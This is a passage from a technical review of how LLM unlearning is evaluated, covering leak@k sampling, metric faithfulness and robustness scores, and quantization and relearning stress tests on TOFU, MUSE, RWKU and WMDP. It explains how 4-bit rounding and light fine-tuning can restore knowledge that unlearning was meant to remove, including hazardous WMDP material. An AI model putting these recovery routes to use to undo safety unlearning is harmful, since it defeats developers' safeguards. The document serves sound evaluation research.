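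On TOFU, all the earlier unlearning methods they tested leaked more as $k$ grew. Their explanation is that once a model samples the first sensitive token, the tokens that follow become very probable, so even a small chance of sampling that first token can expose the whole answer. They propose a training method that adds the most revealing answers to the forget set as training proceeds. On TOFU, it kept leakage near zero even at 128 answers.

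One of their examples from MUSE shows why leak@k needs a control too. The question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, and the answer is 669. Greedy decoding produces nothing useful from the NPO model, but one of 64 sampled answers contains 669. The retrained model never trained on the article, yet its 64 answers also include 669, because a route number is easy to guess in 64 attempts. Leak@k should therefore go into the recovered fraction like any other score, with the same $k$ and sampling settings for all three models.

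Reisizadeh and colleagues found that drawing more samples left the methods in the same order as greedy decoding across almost all benchmarks and settings. A developer may therefore be able to choose between methods using one greedy answer, but cannot rely on it to claim that a model will not reveal something.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had argued earlier for judging the distribution of a model's outputs. In their tests of harmful replies, sampling revealed significantly more toxicity than greedy decoding in every model they tested. Their analysis, like leak@k, holds the question fixed, and a different question may bring out different material. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) illustrates this risk with NPO and RMU by computing seven existing metrics on the forget set and on surrogate text generated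 for it. The surrogate text often looked less thoroughly unlearned than the forget set, so even a good metric can mislead when applied only to the text used in unlearning.

### Testing the metrics on known models

A metric is useful only if it gives high scores to models that hold the knowledge and low scores to models that don't. Dorna and colleagues checked 12 metrics on models they had trained for this test, so they knew which ones held the knowledge. They used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions.

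Thirty of the models had learned the forget-set facts, either from the original questions and answers, from paraphrases, or from Wikipedia-style biographies. The other thirty had not learned the facts and had trained on the retain set alone, or with either false answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of real celebrities added. Each of these six versions was trained at five learning rates and taken at two points in training, which gives the 60 models. The false answers and celebrity biographies resemble the real forget set in form, so a metric that responds only to a familiar style will wrongly give models trained on them high scores.

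*Faithfulness* is the AUC for telling the two groups apart:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \text{AUC}\big(m(P),\, m(N)\big)$$

Here $m(P)$ and $m(N)$ are the metric's scores for the models with and without the knowledge. Truth ratio had the highest result, 0.95. Three of the four membership-inference attacks reached 0.92 or 0.93, as did extraction strength. ROUGE reached 0.79, so a model without the knowledge outscored a model with it about one time in five.

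In the second part, Dorna and colleagues tested whether a low score can be trusted after a stress test. They started with roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods and kept those that stayed within the 20% limit on lost utility mentioned earlier and scored below the threshold that best separated the two groups of 30. A developer might release these models, because they still work and the metric indicates that they have forgotten. If their scores jump after the stress test, the metric was wrong to indicate forgetting. Each metric has its own threshold, so the robustness scores of different metrics come from different sets of models.

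For the relearning test, Dorna and colleagues trained the models for one pass over the whole forget set. For the quantization test, they reduced the weights to 4 bits and used only models unlearned at their lowest learning rate, where earlier work had found quantization most effective. They also tried a test on hidden states but left it out of the ranking because nearly every metric scored 1 or close to it.

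Write $m$ for a score before the intervention and $m'$ for the score after it. The relearning score $R$ is the capped ratio already introduced alongside the recovered fraction, and $Q$ is the score for quantization:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{ret}} - m_{\text{ret}}}{m'_{\text{unl}} - m_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right) \qquad Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unl}}}{m'_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right)$$

$R$ is low when unlearned models regain the knowledge faster than the retrained model learns it. $Q$ is low when scores rise after quantization, even though quantization adds no knowledge.

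The formula for $Q$ above differs from the one in the original paper. Dorna and colleagues label scores before an intervention $a$ and scores after it $b$, and then print $b$ divided by $a$. Read literally, that gives the maximum rating to a metric whose score quadruples after quantization, which contradicts their own requirement that the score should not rise under a benign change. The version above follows Lee, Kim and Jo, who restate the formula as the score before divided by the score after, which fits the requirement. Swapping the labels does not affect the relearning formula, because it changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

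Dorna and colleagues combine the scores with harmonic means:

$$\text{Robustness} = \text{HM}(R, Q) \qquad \text{Overall} = \text{HM}(\text{Faithfulness}, \text{Robustness})$$

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. This rules out a metric that always returns the same number, which would be perfectly robust but uninformative.

Extraction strength came first overall with 0.85, scoring 0.95 under quantization and 0.68 under relearning. Exact memorization came second with 0.80. Truth ratio fell to joint third because its relearning score was only 0.43. It separates models that hold the facts from models that never did, but many unlearned models that passed it then recovered the facts much faster than the retrained model learned them. Paraphrased probability showed the opposite pattern, with 0.98 under relearning and 0.71 for faithfulness. Min-K membership inference scored 0.48 under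 quantization, and Dorna and colleagues caution against relying on such attacks alone. They also note that Qizhou Wang and colleagues had already favoured extraction strength in a smaller comparison of how closely scores before and after an attack correlate.

The ranking applies to one small model and one benchmark of short invented facts. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of evaluation on 13 metrics for models that take images as well as text. The best overall was BLEU, a measure of word overlap related to ROUGE, although ROUGE had come only eighth of 12 on TOFU. Their forgetting metrics do not include extraction strength, so the two results don't directly conflict. In both evaluations, a statistical comparison of truth ratios was the most faithful metric but did less well on robustness.

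### Should a falling score count against a metric?

Lee, Kim and Jo object that the formulas penalise a score only for rising. Quantization can make a model write worse, and its ROUGE score then falls although it has lost no knowledge. The cap at 1 turns that fall into a perfect mark. They propose formulas that treat movement in either direction alike:

$$Q_{\text{sym}} = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|} \qquad R_{\text{sym}} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}$$

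where $\Delta = m' - m$ is a model's change in score. Two changes of the same size show the difference:

| Score before and after quantization | Original $Q$ | Symmetric $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 rises to 0.40 | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40 |
| 0.40 falls to 0.10 | 4, capped at 1 | 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40 |

The symmetric formula penalizes falls more, as intended, but penalizes rises less. For any rise it equals $2Q/(1+Q)$, which is at least as large as $Q$. Both versions depend on ratios, so they penalize a rise from 0.001 to 0.004 as much as a rise from 0.10 to 0.40. This matters because the filters select models with low scores.

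Lee, Kim and Jo then repeated the evaluation with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from Dorna and colleagues and the second from Lee, Kim and Jo.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.77 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.59 → 0.61 |
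| Truth ratio | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.23 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.73 → 0.78 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.90 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 → 0.46 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| Min-K membership inference | 0.67 → 0.77 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.57 → 0.53 |

The new formula may not account for all of these changes, because the models changed as well. Dorna and colleagues used only the lowest learning rate in their quantization test, whereas the 150 models cover several.

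If both papers average over models, the formula cannot fully explain the increase in Min-K under quantization. When the original formula gives an average of 0.48, the symmetric one can give the same models at most $2 \times 0.48 / 1.48$, or 0.65. The reported value is 0.92, so most of the increase must come from the models or some other difference in set-up. A pool with higher learning rates would have this effect if fewer of its models recover under quantization. Paraphrased probability also exceeds its limit, with 0.85 against 0.75. The improvements in extraction strength are within their limits, so the formula alone could account for them.

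ROUGE's result is more surprising. Lee, Kim and Jo used it as their example when they objected to the quantization formula, yet its quantization score is 0.93 in both studies. Its fall from 0.70 to 0.46 comes mainly from relearning, where its score drops from 0.48 to 0.20. They attribute the low relearning score to unlearned models that regain the answers far faster than the retrained model learns them, but in that case the symmetric formula gives a higher score than the original one. If their explanation is right, the drop in the relearning score reflects a different set of models, not a stricter formula. Applying both formulas to the same set of models would settle the question.

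Even the faithfulness scores differed between the two studies, although both define faithfulness in the same way. Exact memorization fell from 0.90 in one study to 0.82 in the other, and ROUGE fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Differences of a few hundredths between metrics are therefore too small to base a choice on.

Extraction strength is the safest choice among the metrics that need only a model's outputs, since it led that group in both studies. Lee, Kim and Jo's own metric, which transplants hidden states from one model into another, scored highest of all 20, at 0.95. They scored it with their own formula and only on TOFU, so an independent test would carry more weight. Their comparison also shows that a metric can be stable under quantization without being informative. A measure of how similarly two models represent the same text scored 0.997 under quantization, but 0.65 for faithfulness and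 0.01 under relearning.

Whether to penalise falling scores depends on the purpose of the test. An auditor who wants to avoid passing a model that still holds the knowledge is most concerned about scores that rise after quantization, which the original formula focuses on. A researcher comparing models at different precisions needs a score that rises or falls only when the knowledge does, and the symmetric formula checks for this. Publishing the scores before and after each intervention lets readers apply either formula.

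### Matching the measure to the claim

Extraction strength requires a fixed text for the model to complete, so it suits a claim about records, where the developer has the documents. Membership inference also suits such a claim because it tests whether someone can tell that a person's data were in the training set, even if the model never repeats the data.

Knowledge of how to do something can be expressed in many ways, so for a claim about a capability, entailment scores on free answers are a better measure than extraction strength. The tester should also measure multiple-choice accuracy, because some models rank the right option first but decline to write it. Tests of general ability that require written answers then show whether the model can still answer anything. For a claim about ordinary use, the tester should sample answers at the settings the service uses and choose $k$ based on how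 often a user could plausibly ask.

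## Testing with quantization

Quantization is the easiest of the stress tests to run. It needs no forget-set text or training, and anyone with the weights can do it by changing one loading option. Developers also quantize models to save memory, since seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. An audit at 16 bits may therefore test a different model from the one people use.

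### Running the test

1. Score the original, unlearned and retrained models on the forget and retain sets at full precision, usually 16 bits.
2. Quantize all three with the same software, number of bits and settings.
3. Score them again with the same questions and decoding settings.
4. Calculate the recovered fraction from the three quantized scores, and report the retain scores beside it.
5. Repeat at 8 and 4 bits, on unlearned models from several random seeds.

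Step 2 covers all three models because rounding damages every model to some degree. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on MUSE questions about the Harry Potter books. The original model's score fell from 59.4 at full precision to 36.8 at 4 bits, and the retrained model's fell from 28.9 to 24.1. One unlearned model scored 34.6 at 4 bits. Using the other two models' 4-bit scores as references, its recovered fraction is 10.5/12.7, or 0.83. A tester who used their full-precision scores instead would get 5.7/30.5, or 0.19, and might report that little of the knowledge had returned.

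The result of a quantization test can vary a lot with the random seed. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) ran SalUn, which changes only the weights most involved in the forget set, with three different seeds. Forget-set accuracy was about 0.01 each time, but rose to 0.051, 0.102 and 0.147 after simulated 4-bit rounding.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

The simplest quantizer, round-to-nearest, lays a grid of equally spaced values over a group of weights and moves each weight to the closest one. For $N$ bits, Zhang and colleagues give the spacing $\Delta$ and the rounded weight as

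$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}} \qquad Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

In the paper's example, the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits the quantization step is 200/8, or 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. At 8 bits the step is 200/128, or 1.5625, so only weights between about −0.78 and 0.78 round to 0.

Unlearning tends to change weights very little. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, whereas MUSE unlearns at $10^{-5}$ and TOFU at $10^{-5}$ or less. The retain term also discourages large changes. If most unlearned weights round to the same values as the original ones, the quantized unlearned model is nearly identical to the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

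Whether a change to a weight survives quantization depends on the size of the change and on where the weight sits between two rounding boundaries. In the 4-bit example, a weight of 12.4 that rises by 0.5 crosses the boundary at 12.5 and rounds to 25 instead of 0, while a weight of −12 that rises by 24 still rounds to 0. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that the change must exceed the step and in another that it must exceed half the step, but neither is strictly required.

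If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, a change $\delta$ smaller than the step crosses a boundary with probability

$$P(\text{rounded value changes}) \approx \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

A change of 0.5 would then alter 2% of the rounded weights at 4 bits (0.5/25) and 32% at 8 bits (0.5/1.5625). These percentages follow from the rounding formula and the assumption of an even spread, and are not in the paper.

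The same arithmetic shows that rounding preserves the average size of small updates but destroys their pattern. At 4 bits, 2% of the weights jump by 25, which averages 0.5 per weight, the same as the original change. A small shift in every weight becomes a large jump in a few of them, more or less at random, and at 4 bits there are one-sixteenth as many jumps as at 8 bits to carry the effect of the unlearning.

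In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how many weights keep the same rounded value after unlearning. They applied gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, to a Llama 2 model trained on the MUSE news articles. Weights changed by about 0.00003 on average, and 83% did not change at all.

| Precision | Step, one for the whole model | Same rounded value | Same value, with a separate step per weight matrix |
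|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.19% | 83.44% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.00% | 99.94% |

The probability rule gives only a rough estimate here. Dividing the average change by the step predicts that 0.2% of weights change value at 8 bits, but Mishra and Mehreen found 0.8%. At 4 bits it predicts 0.01%, and they found less than 0.005%. The rule assumes that weights are spread evenly, but real weights cluster around zero.

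The simplest version of the explanation also doesn't fit the 8-bit results well. By their figure, about 99% of the weights round to the same value before and after unlearning at 8 bits, but 8-bit models largely keep their unlearning, as the next results show. The few weights that still differ must account for most of the unlearning. A tester therefore can't predict recovery from the share of matching weights and has to score the quantized model.

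### Results on MUSE

Zhang and colleagues published their study in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each in three versions: on its own, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They trained models to unlearn the news articles and the Harry Potter novels in MUSE at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

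At 8 bits, ROUGE scores for continuing the text word for word moved by at most 1.2 points for the four methods with a retain term. The original model's score on the news fell much more, from 58.4 to 40.8, and the study has no 8-bit retrained model, so nobody can calculate a recovered fraction at this precision. At 4 bits, most of the forgotten material came back. By the study's calculation, the share of the knowledge that these four methods retained rose on average from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits.

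That percentage appears to be a plain ratio. Their own worked example divides 75.6, the word-for-word score on the books after gradient ascent with the KL penalty, by the quantized original's 85.3 and gets 89%. A plain ratio credits the unlearned model with knowledge that the retrained model would have shown too. With the retrained model's 4-bit score of 13.6, the recovered fraction is

$$\rho = \frac{75.6 - 13.6}{85.3 - 13.6} = 0.86$$

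The correction hardly matters there because the retrained model scores so low. It matters more for the news articles after gradient ascent with retain-set training, where the scores at 4 bits are 25.0 for the unlearned model, 34.2 for the original and 18.5 for the retrained one:

$$\rho = \frac{25.0 - 18.5}{34.2 - 18.5} = 0.41$$

The plain ratio gives 0.73. The table applies the same correction to all four methods, using the published 4-bit scores.

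| Method | News, word for word | News, questions | Books, word for word | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average is 0.76, which is lower than the published 83% but still far too high to show that the methods work. The choice of measure matters most in the first row. On the books, gradient ascent with retain-set training looks almost perfect when measured by word-for-word recall, scoring 0.06, but it scores 0.76 on questions about the same novels. The plain ratio for word-for-word recall would have been 0.21.

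Two other observations support the idea that rounding pulls the unlearned model back towards the original rather than merely making it worse. Retain scores on the news data rose almost to the quantized original's level. After gradient ascent with retain-set training, for example, rounding raised the score from 34.2 to 47.7, compared with 48.2 for the quantized original. The same unlearned model's privacy score went from 87.1 to −99.1, on a measure where 0 matches the retrained model and the original scores −99.8.

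Most of these models were already damaged before quantization. The retain score had fallen by more than 20% in seven of the eight combinations of method and dataset. The exception was NPO with retain-set training on the books. After quantization, that model recovered 0.73 of the word-for-word score and 0.61 of the question score, so even the only model a developer might have released failed the test.

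The recovery also occurs with more careful quantization methods than round-to-nearest. Zhang and colleagues repeated the news test with GPTQ and AWQ, which use a sample of general text to reduce quantization error. For gradient ascent with retain-set training, the word-for-word scores were 24.8 with GPTQ and 25.2 with AWQ, against 25.0 with round-to-nearest. Preserving the model's behaviour on general text does not require preserving the effects of unlearning on the forget set.

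### Cases without recovery

Fan and colleagues quantized NPO and RMU models on both the MUSE books and WMDP. Their table gives the MUSE results as question-answering scores out of 100 and the WMDP results as the share of multiple-choice questions the model got right.

| Benchmark and method | Forget set: full, 8 bits, 4 bits | Retained ability: full, 8 bits, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE books, NPO | 2.10, 2.12, 30.30 | 55.31, 52.89, 48.79 |
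| MUSE books, RMU | 24.44, 24.06, 8.16 | 59.55, 55.80, 25.84 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 0.27, 0.27, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.59, 0.56 |

As before, NPO on the books shows no rise at 8 bits and a large rise at 4 bits. Fan and colleagues did not quantize an original or retrained model for comparison. If the reference values from Zhang and colleagues apply to this set-up, the recovered fraction is 6.2/12.7, or 0.49.

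Quantization lowered the RMU model's forget-set score on the books from 24.44 to 8.16, but it also damaged the model. The retain score more than halved, and 8.16 is well below the 24.1 that the quantized retrained model scored in the other study. The lower forget-set score is therefore weak evidence that the model forgot more of the novels.

Zhang and colleagues had found the reverse for RMU on the same books. Their RMU model scored 0 on both forget-set and retain-set questions at full precision, but 29.3 and 41.8 respectively at 4 bits. Quantization partly restored the knowledge that the model had lost in unlearning, including the material it was meant to forget. The two groups presumably got opposite results because they trained RMU differently, so any result for RMU under quantization should be reported with the training settings.

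On WMDP, neither method showed any recovery, even with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where NPO stayed at 0.36 and RMU went from 0.32 to 0.29. These are all multiple-choice scores, though, and a partial recovery might show up first in written answers. The MMLU scores were stable enough to rule out a collapse like RMU's on the books.

### Why some models recover and others don't

Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the benchmark and the unlearning objective, and that removing particular documents is less stable than removing a capability. A plausible reason is that, with MUSE, a short round of fine-tuning put the material into the model just before unlearning, so little in the model may have to change to hide it.

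Results on RWKU, which starts from an ordinary model's knowledge of famous people, count against that reason. Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised the score on direct questions from 27.6 to 49.3 for gradient ascent and from 25.7 to 47.3 for training to refuse. On adversarial questions, the refusal-trained model's score rose from 34.2 to 66.9. NPO rose less, from 36.1 to 42.7 on direct questions. They did not quantize the original model on this benchmark, but quantization normally lowers scores, so rises of about 20 points are hard to explain except as recovery of knowledge from pretraining.

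The size of the weight changes explains more of the evidence, including the difference between 8 and 4 bits and why retain scores return along with forget scores. It could also explain the WMDP results. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues searched learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, up to five times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used on MUSE, and NPO's low MMLU score suggests that training changed the model a good deal. But neither group published the weight changes for both benchmarks, so the comparison is indirect.

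Learning rate is a poor substitute for measuring how far the weights move. The number of training steps and the strength of the retain term also affect that distance, and a high rate changes the model in other ways. A fairer test would be to unlearn on one benchmark at several learning rates, record the weight changes and quantize each model that still works. Running the same series on both MUSE and WMDP would show whether the kind of task has a separate effect.

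Khan and Sohel offer another explanation, that recovery grows with the difficulty of the dataset. They compare questions about ten historical figures, TOFU, and the MUSE news articles. Gradient ascent showed no recovery on the historical figures and clear recovery on TOFU in their simulation. On the news articles, gradient ascent never made the model forget the material, with forget-set accuracy at 0.48 before rounding and 0.46 after. Because there was nothing to recover on this hardest dataset, the evidence for the trend comes from only two datasets.

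### Simulated and real 4-bit models

Many developers unlearn with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Khan and Sohel used LoRA to unlearn on a Llama 3 8B model whose frozen weights were already at 4 bits, then simulated 4-bit rounding in their own code instead of using a standard quantizer. After this rounding, forget-set accuracy on TOFU rose from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent and from 0.008 to 0.151 for gradient difference, while retain-set accuracy barely changed.

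They also ran a more realistic check. They merged the additional weights into the model, saved it at 16 bits and reloaded it with bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library. The table gives their forget-set accuracies. (SAF is their own method, which comes up again below.)

| Method | 16 bits | Simulated 4 bits | Real 4 bits | Real 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.070 | 0.262 | 0.014 | 0.110 |
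| SalUn | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| Gradient difference | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 0.071 |
| SAF | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.045 |

The real 4-bit models showed no recovery, and their accuracy on the forget set fell. The real 8-bit models, which the simulation had predicted to be safe, showed a modest rise for two methods. Khan and Sohel suggest that the real 4-bit format, which spaces its values unevenly, compresses the contribution of the LoRA weights. But if those weights hold the unlearning, compressing their contribution should bring knowledge back, so the explanation is hard to accept as it stands. The check includes no retain-set scores, so damage to the models could also explain the drop.

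The 8-bit simulation has a more obvious problem, which is that forget-set accuracy is exactly 0.000 for every method, including NPO, RMU and a third method whose models had never forgotten the authors and scored between 0.57 and 0.64 before quantization. Harmless rounding would have left those scores about the same. A drop from about 0.6 to zero looks far more like a broken model than proof that 8-bit quantization is harmless, which is how Khan and Sohel interpret it. One possible cause is that the 8-bit version uses a single step size for all weights, whereas the 4-bit version sets one for each row. A single very large weight could then make the 8-bit grid coarser than the 4-bit one. A retain score at 8 bits would have exposed the fault.

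Simulated rounding is useful for studying the mechanism, but a tester judging a model should load it with the software that people will use to run it. The published result should name the library and its settings, and say whether any LoRA weights were merged or kept separate.

### Methods designed to survive rounding

If small weight changes are the problem, larger ones might fix it, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to $10^{-4}$. Applying this rate to all the weights wrecked the model in most cases. On the books, the full-precision retain score fell to 0 or close to it for three of the four methods. Their method, SURE, therefore updates only selected parts of the network, such as individual attention blocks. It calculates how strongly the forget loss would change each part and selects the top 1% or 10%.

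The next table shows the scores on the books at 4 bits, before and after adding SURE.

| Method | Word for word | Questions | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 17.9 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 4.8 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 75.6 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 28.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 66.0 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 70.9 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 50.4 → 34.9 |
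| *Original* | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| *Retrained* | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |

SURE nearly eliminates word-for-word recovery. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty scores 16.4, and its recovered fraction falls from 0.86 to 0.04. SURE works less well on questions about the novels. NPO with the KL penalty scores 36.9 on these, slightly above the quantized original, so the model has lost the novels' wording but can still answer questions about them. Only NPO with retain-set training comes close to the retrained model on questions, and its word-for-word recall falls below the retrained model's.

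All four methods do worse on the retain set at 4 bits. At full precision, adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain-set training also reduced its score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 and its score on trivia from 6.7 to 0. Zhang and colleagues present SURE as a first attempt. They acknowledge that results depend strongly on the training settings and that the resulting models can be unstable.

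The published figures are also inconsistent. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty, the full-precision word-for-word score on the books is 13.0 in the main results but 23.8 in the comparison with SURE. The 4-bit score is 75.6 in both places, so the recovered fractions above stand, but estimates of how much SURE worsens the full-precision score depend on which table is used.

Mishra and Mehreen tried to get the same protection by changing the loss. For each forget-set example, their method penalises the unlearned model if its raw output scores are within 0.5 of the original model's. They argue that an output gap of this size requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. This doesn't follow, because millions of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output. Plain gradient ascent can suppress a model's output this way while changing the weights by an average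 of 0.00003.

Their results on the news articles support this. At 4 bits, gradient ascent with retain-set training had a word-for-word score of 24.4 without the extra loss and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, across the ten settings they tried. The quantized original model scored 36.2. Question scores ranged from 47.4 to 53.1 with the loss, against 49.5 without it. Mishra and Mehreen nevertheless report much better robustness and single out one setting for its near-zero privacy score. That score was measured at 16 bits, where the model still scored 54.7 on questions about the articles, higher than any of the ten settings at 4 bits. At 4 bits, its privacy score was −99.8, the same as the original model's.

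Khan and Sohel's SAF method includes quantization in training. At each step, it calculates the forget loss on both the current weights and a 4-bit version of them, and increases both losses while a retain term is meant to preserve the model's other knowledge. On TOFU, forget-set accuracy stayed between 0.040 and 0.044 at 16 bits and simulated 4 bits. Khan and Sohel give the model a "durability certificate" because its accuracy remains below 0.05.

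That model's retain accuracy was 0.045, compared with 0.521 for gradient ascent. It gets almost everything wrong, both about the invented authors it should forget and about those it should remember. With a weaker penalty on the rounded weights, retain accuracy was 0.317, but forget-set accuracy was 0.275 even before quantization. Khan and Sohel found no setting in between that made the model forget the first group, remember the second and stay that way after rounding. They say the certified model is not ready for use and regard it as proof that the certificate is attainable. A model that answers nothing would also qualify, so the certificate needs a minimum retain score to mean much.

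### What a pass and a fail show

An unlearned model fails the test if its quantized version still works and has a recovered fraction clearly above zero. Because quantization is a benign intervention, a failure is enough to refute a claim of removal, whether or not the developer meant to serve a 4-bit copy.

An unlearned model's raw score can rise after quantization without the model failing the test. After plain NPO, the score on questions about the MUSE news articles rose from 0 at full precision to 25.4 at 4 bits. The quantized retrained model scored 36.0, so the recovered fraction was still negative, at −0.58. Retain scores also rose from 0 to 27.9, which suggests that much of what returned was the general ability to answer questions.

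Passing this test shows that the effects of unlearning survived one form of compression. If the developer claims only that the model won't reveal the material in ordinary use, and the test used the same quantized copy that people will use, a pass is direct evidence for that claim. It is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a model that only suppresses the knowledge would also pass if its weights had changed enough. Methods like SURE are designed to make changes that survive rounding, without checking whether the knowledge remains.

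Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, is a useful companion test to quantization because the remaining weights keep their exact values, including any change that unlearning made. Pruning therefore doesn't systematically return them to their values before unlearning. Fan and colleagues list it alongside quantization as a way to bring back forgotten content, but they don't test it. The test requires the same controls, with the same share of weights removed from all three models.

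If unlearning ruins a model's ability to answer questions in general, the model will falsely pass the test. Plain gradient ascent reduced some MUSE models to 0 on both forget-set and retain-set questions, and they stayed at 0 when Zhang and colleagues quantized them to 8 and 4 bits. Testers should compare the quantized model's retain score with those of the quantized original and retrained models, and treat the result as inconclusive if the score is far below both.

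Evaluators should still quantize a model that looks ruined at full precision. In the experiment by Mishra and Mehreen, a model unlearned using gradient ascent with retain-set training scored only 0.7 on the retain set, which would normally disqualify it. When quantized to 4 bits, the same model scored 49.0 on the retain set and 49.5 on questions about the forgotten articles.

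## Testing with relearning

An unlearned model can pass a quantization test just because its weights changed a lot, even though they still contain the knowledge. Relearning can recover that knowledge, because further training can reverse large weight changes as well as small ones. But training also adds information, so a relearning test depends far more on its controls than a quantization test does.

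### Running the test

1. Divide the forget-set facts into a training group and a scoring group, so that knowing the first group doesn't help anyone guess the second.
2. Choose the training text, which may be the training group or something further from the forget set.
3. Train the original, unlearned and retrained models on it with the same optimiser, batch size, learning rate and trainable weights.
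4. Score all three on the scoring group and the retain set, before training and every few steps.
5. Repeat with other learning rates, with full and low-rank updates, and with other splits.
6. Calculate the recovered fraction at each point and publish the curves.

The choice of training text determines what a rise in the score can mean.

| Training text | What a higher score afterwards may reflect |
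|---|---|
| The whole forget set | Recovery and new learning together, with no unseen facts left to separate them |
| Part of the forget set | Recovery of the other facts, if the retrained model's score on them stays flat |
| Related public text | Recovery, or answers that the text happens to contain or imply |
| Unrelated text | Recovery, or repair of a damaged model's general ability to answer |

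A fact stated in the relearning text can't count as recovered. A model trained on the sentence that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction will name the genre afterwards whether or not it knew it before. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to Lynch and colleagues' early Harry Potter test, where the relearning text directly answered some of the scoring questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

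Keeping the two groups apart takes more than removing identical questions. Deeb and Roger (2024) found in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that many WMDP questions share facts or follow the same template, and their strict filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also made a dataset of invented people with random birth years. In an early version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and relearning brought the birth years back. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of their three unlearning methods.

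Older tests often counted how many steps or examples a model needed to regain its score. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, and that a method that only slows fine-tuning would appear to have removed knowledge. The retrained model's curve provides the baseline. In this invented example, all three models train on public text related to the forget set.

| Training steps | Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Recovered fraction |
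|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 | 6 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 80 | 60 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 82 | 62 | 50 | 0.38 |

The unlearned model scores higher early on, when the retrained model has had little time to learn. By step 200 the retrained model has learned much of the material from the text, and the gap has narrowed. A tester who scored the models only at the end would miss most of the evidence.

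### The first studies of benign relearning

Hu and colleagues released their study in June 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. They did not allow the training text to contain the answer to any scoring question. They call all their tests "benign relearning", including those that train on part of the forget set, which is not benign in the sense used here.

In one test, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten TOFU authors. For each author, they picked one book, removed every question that mentioned it, trained the model on some of the remaining questions and asked for the missing title. After light unlearning, the model produced the title more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning did not always help, and past 40 steps the success rate fell for every version of the model. In a second test, they removed all sentences containing "Hermione"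 or "Granger" from Harry Potter material, and training on the remaining text could still make the model produce the name again.

To test hazardous knowledge, the researchers found public articles on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions and had GPT use them to write general paragraphs that answered none of the scoring questions. GPT-4 then rated answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The following results are for one seven-billion-parameter model with low-rank unlearning (LoRA).

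| Model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |
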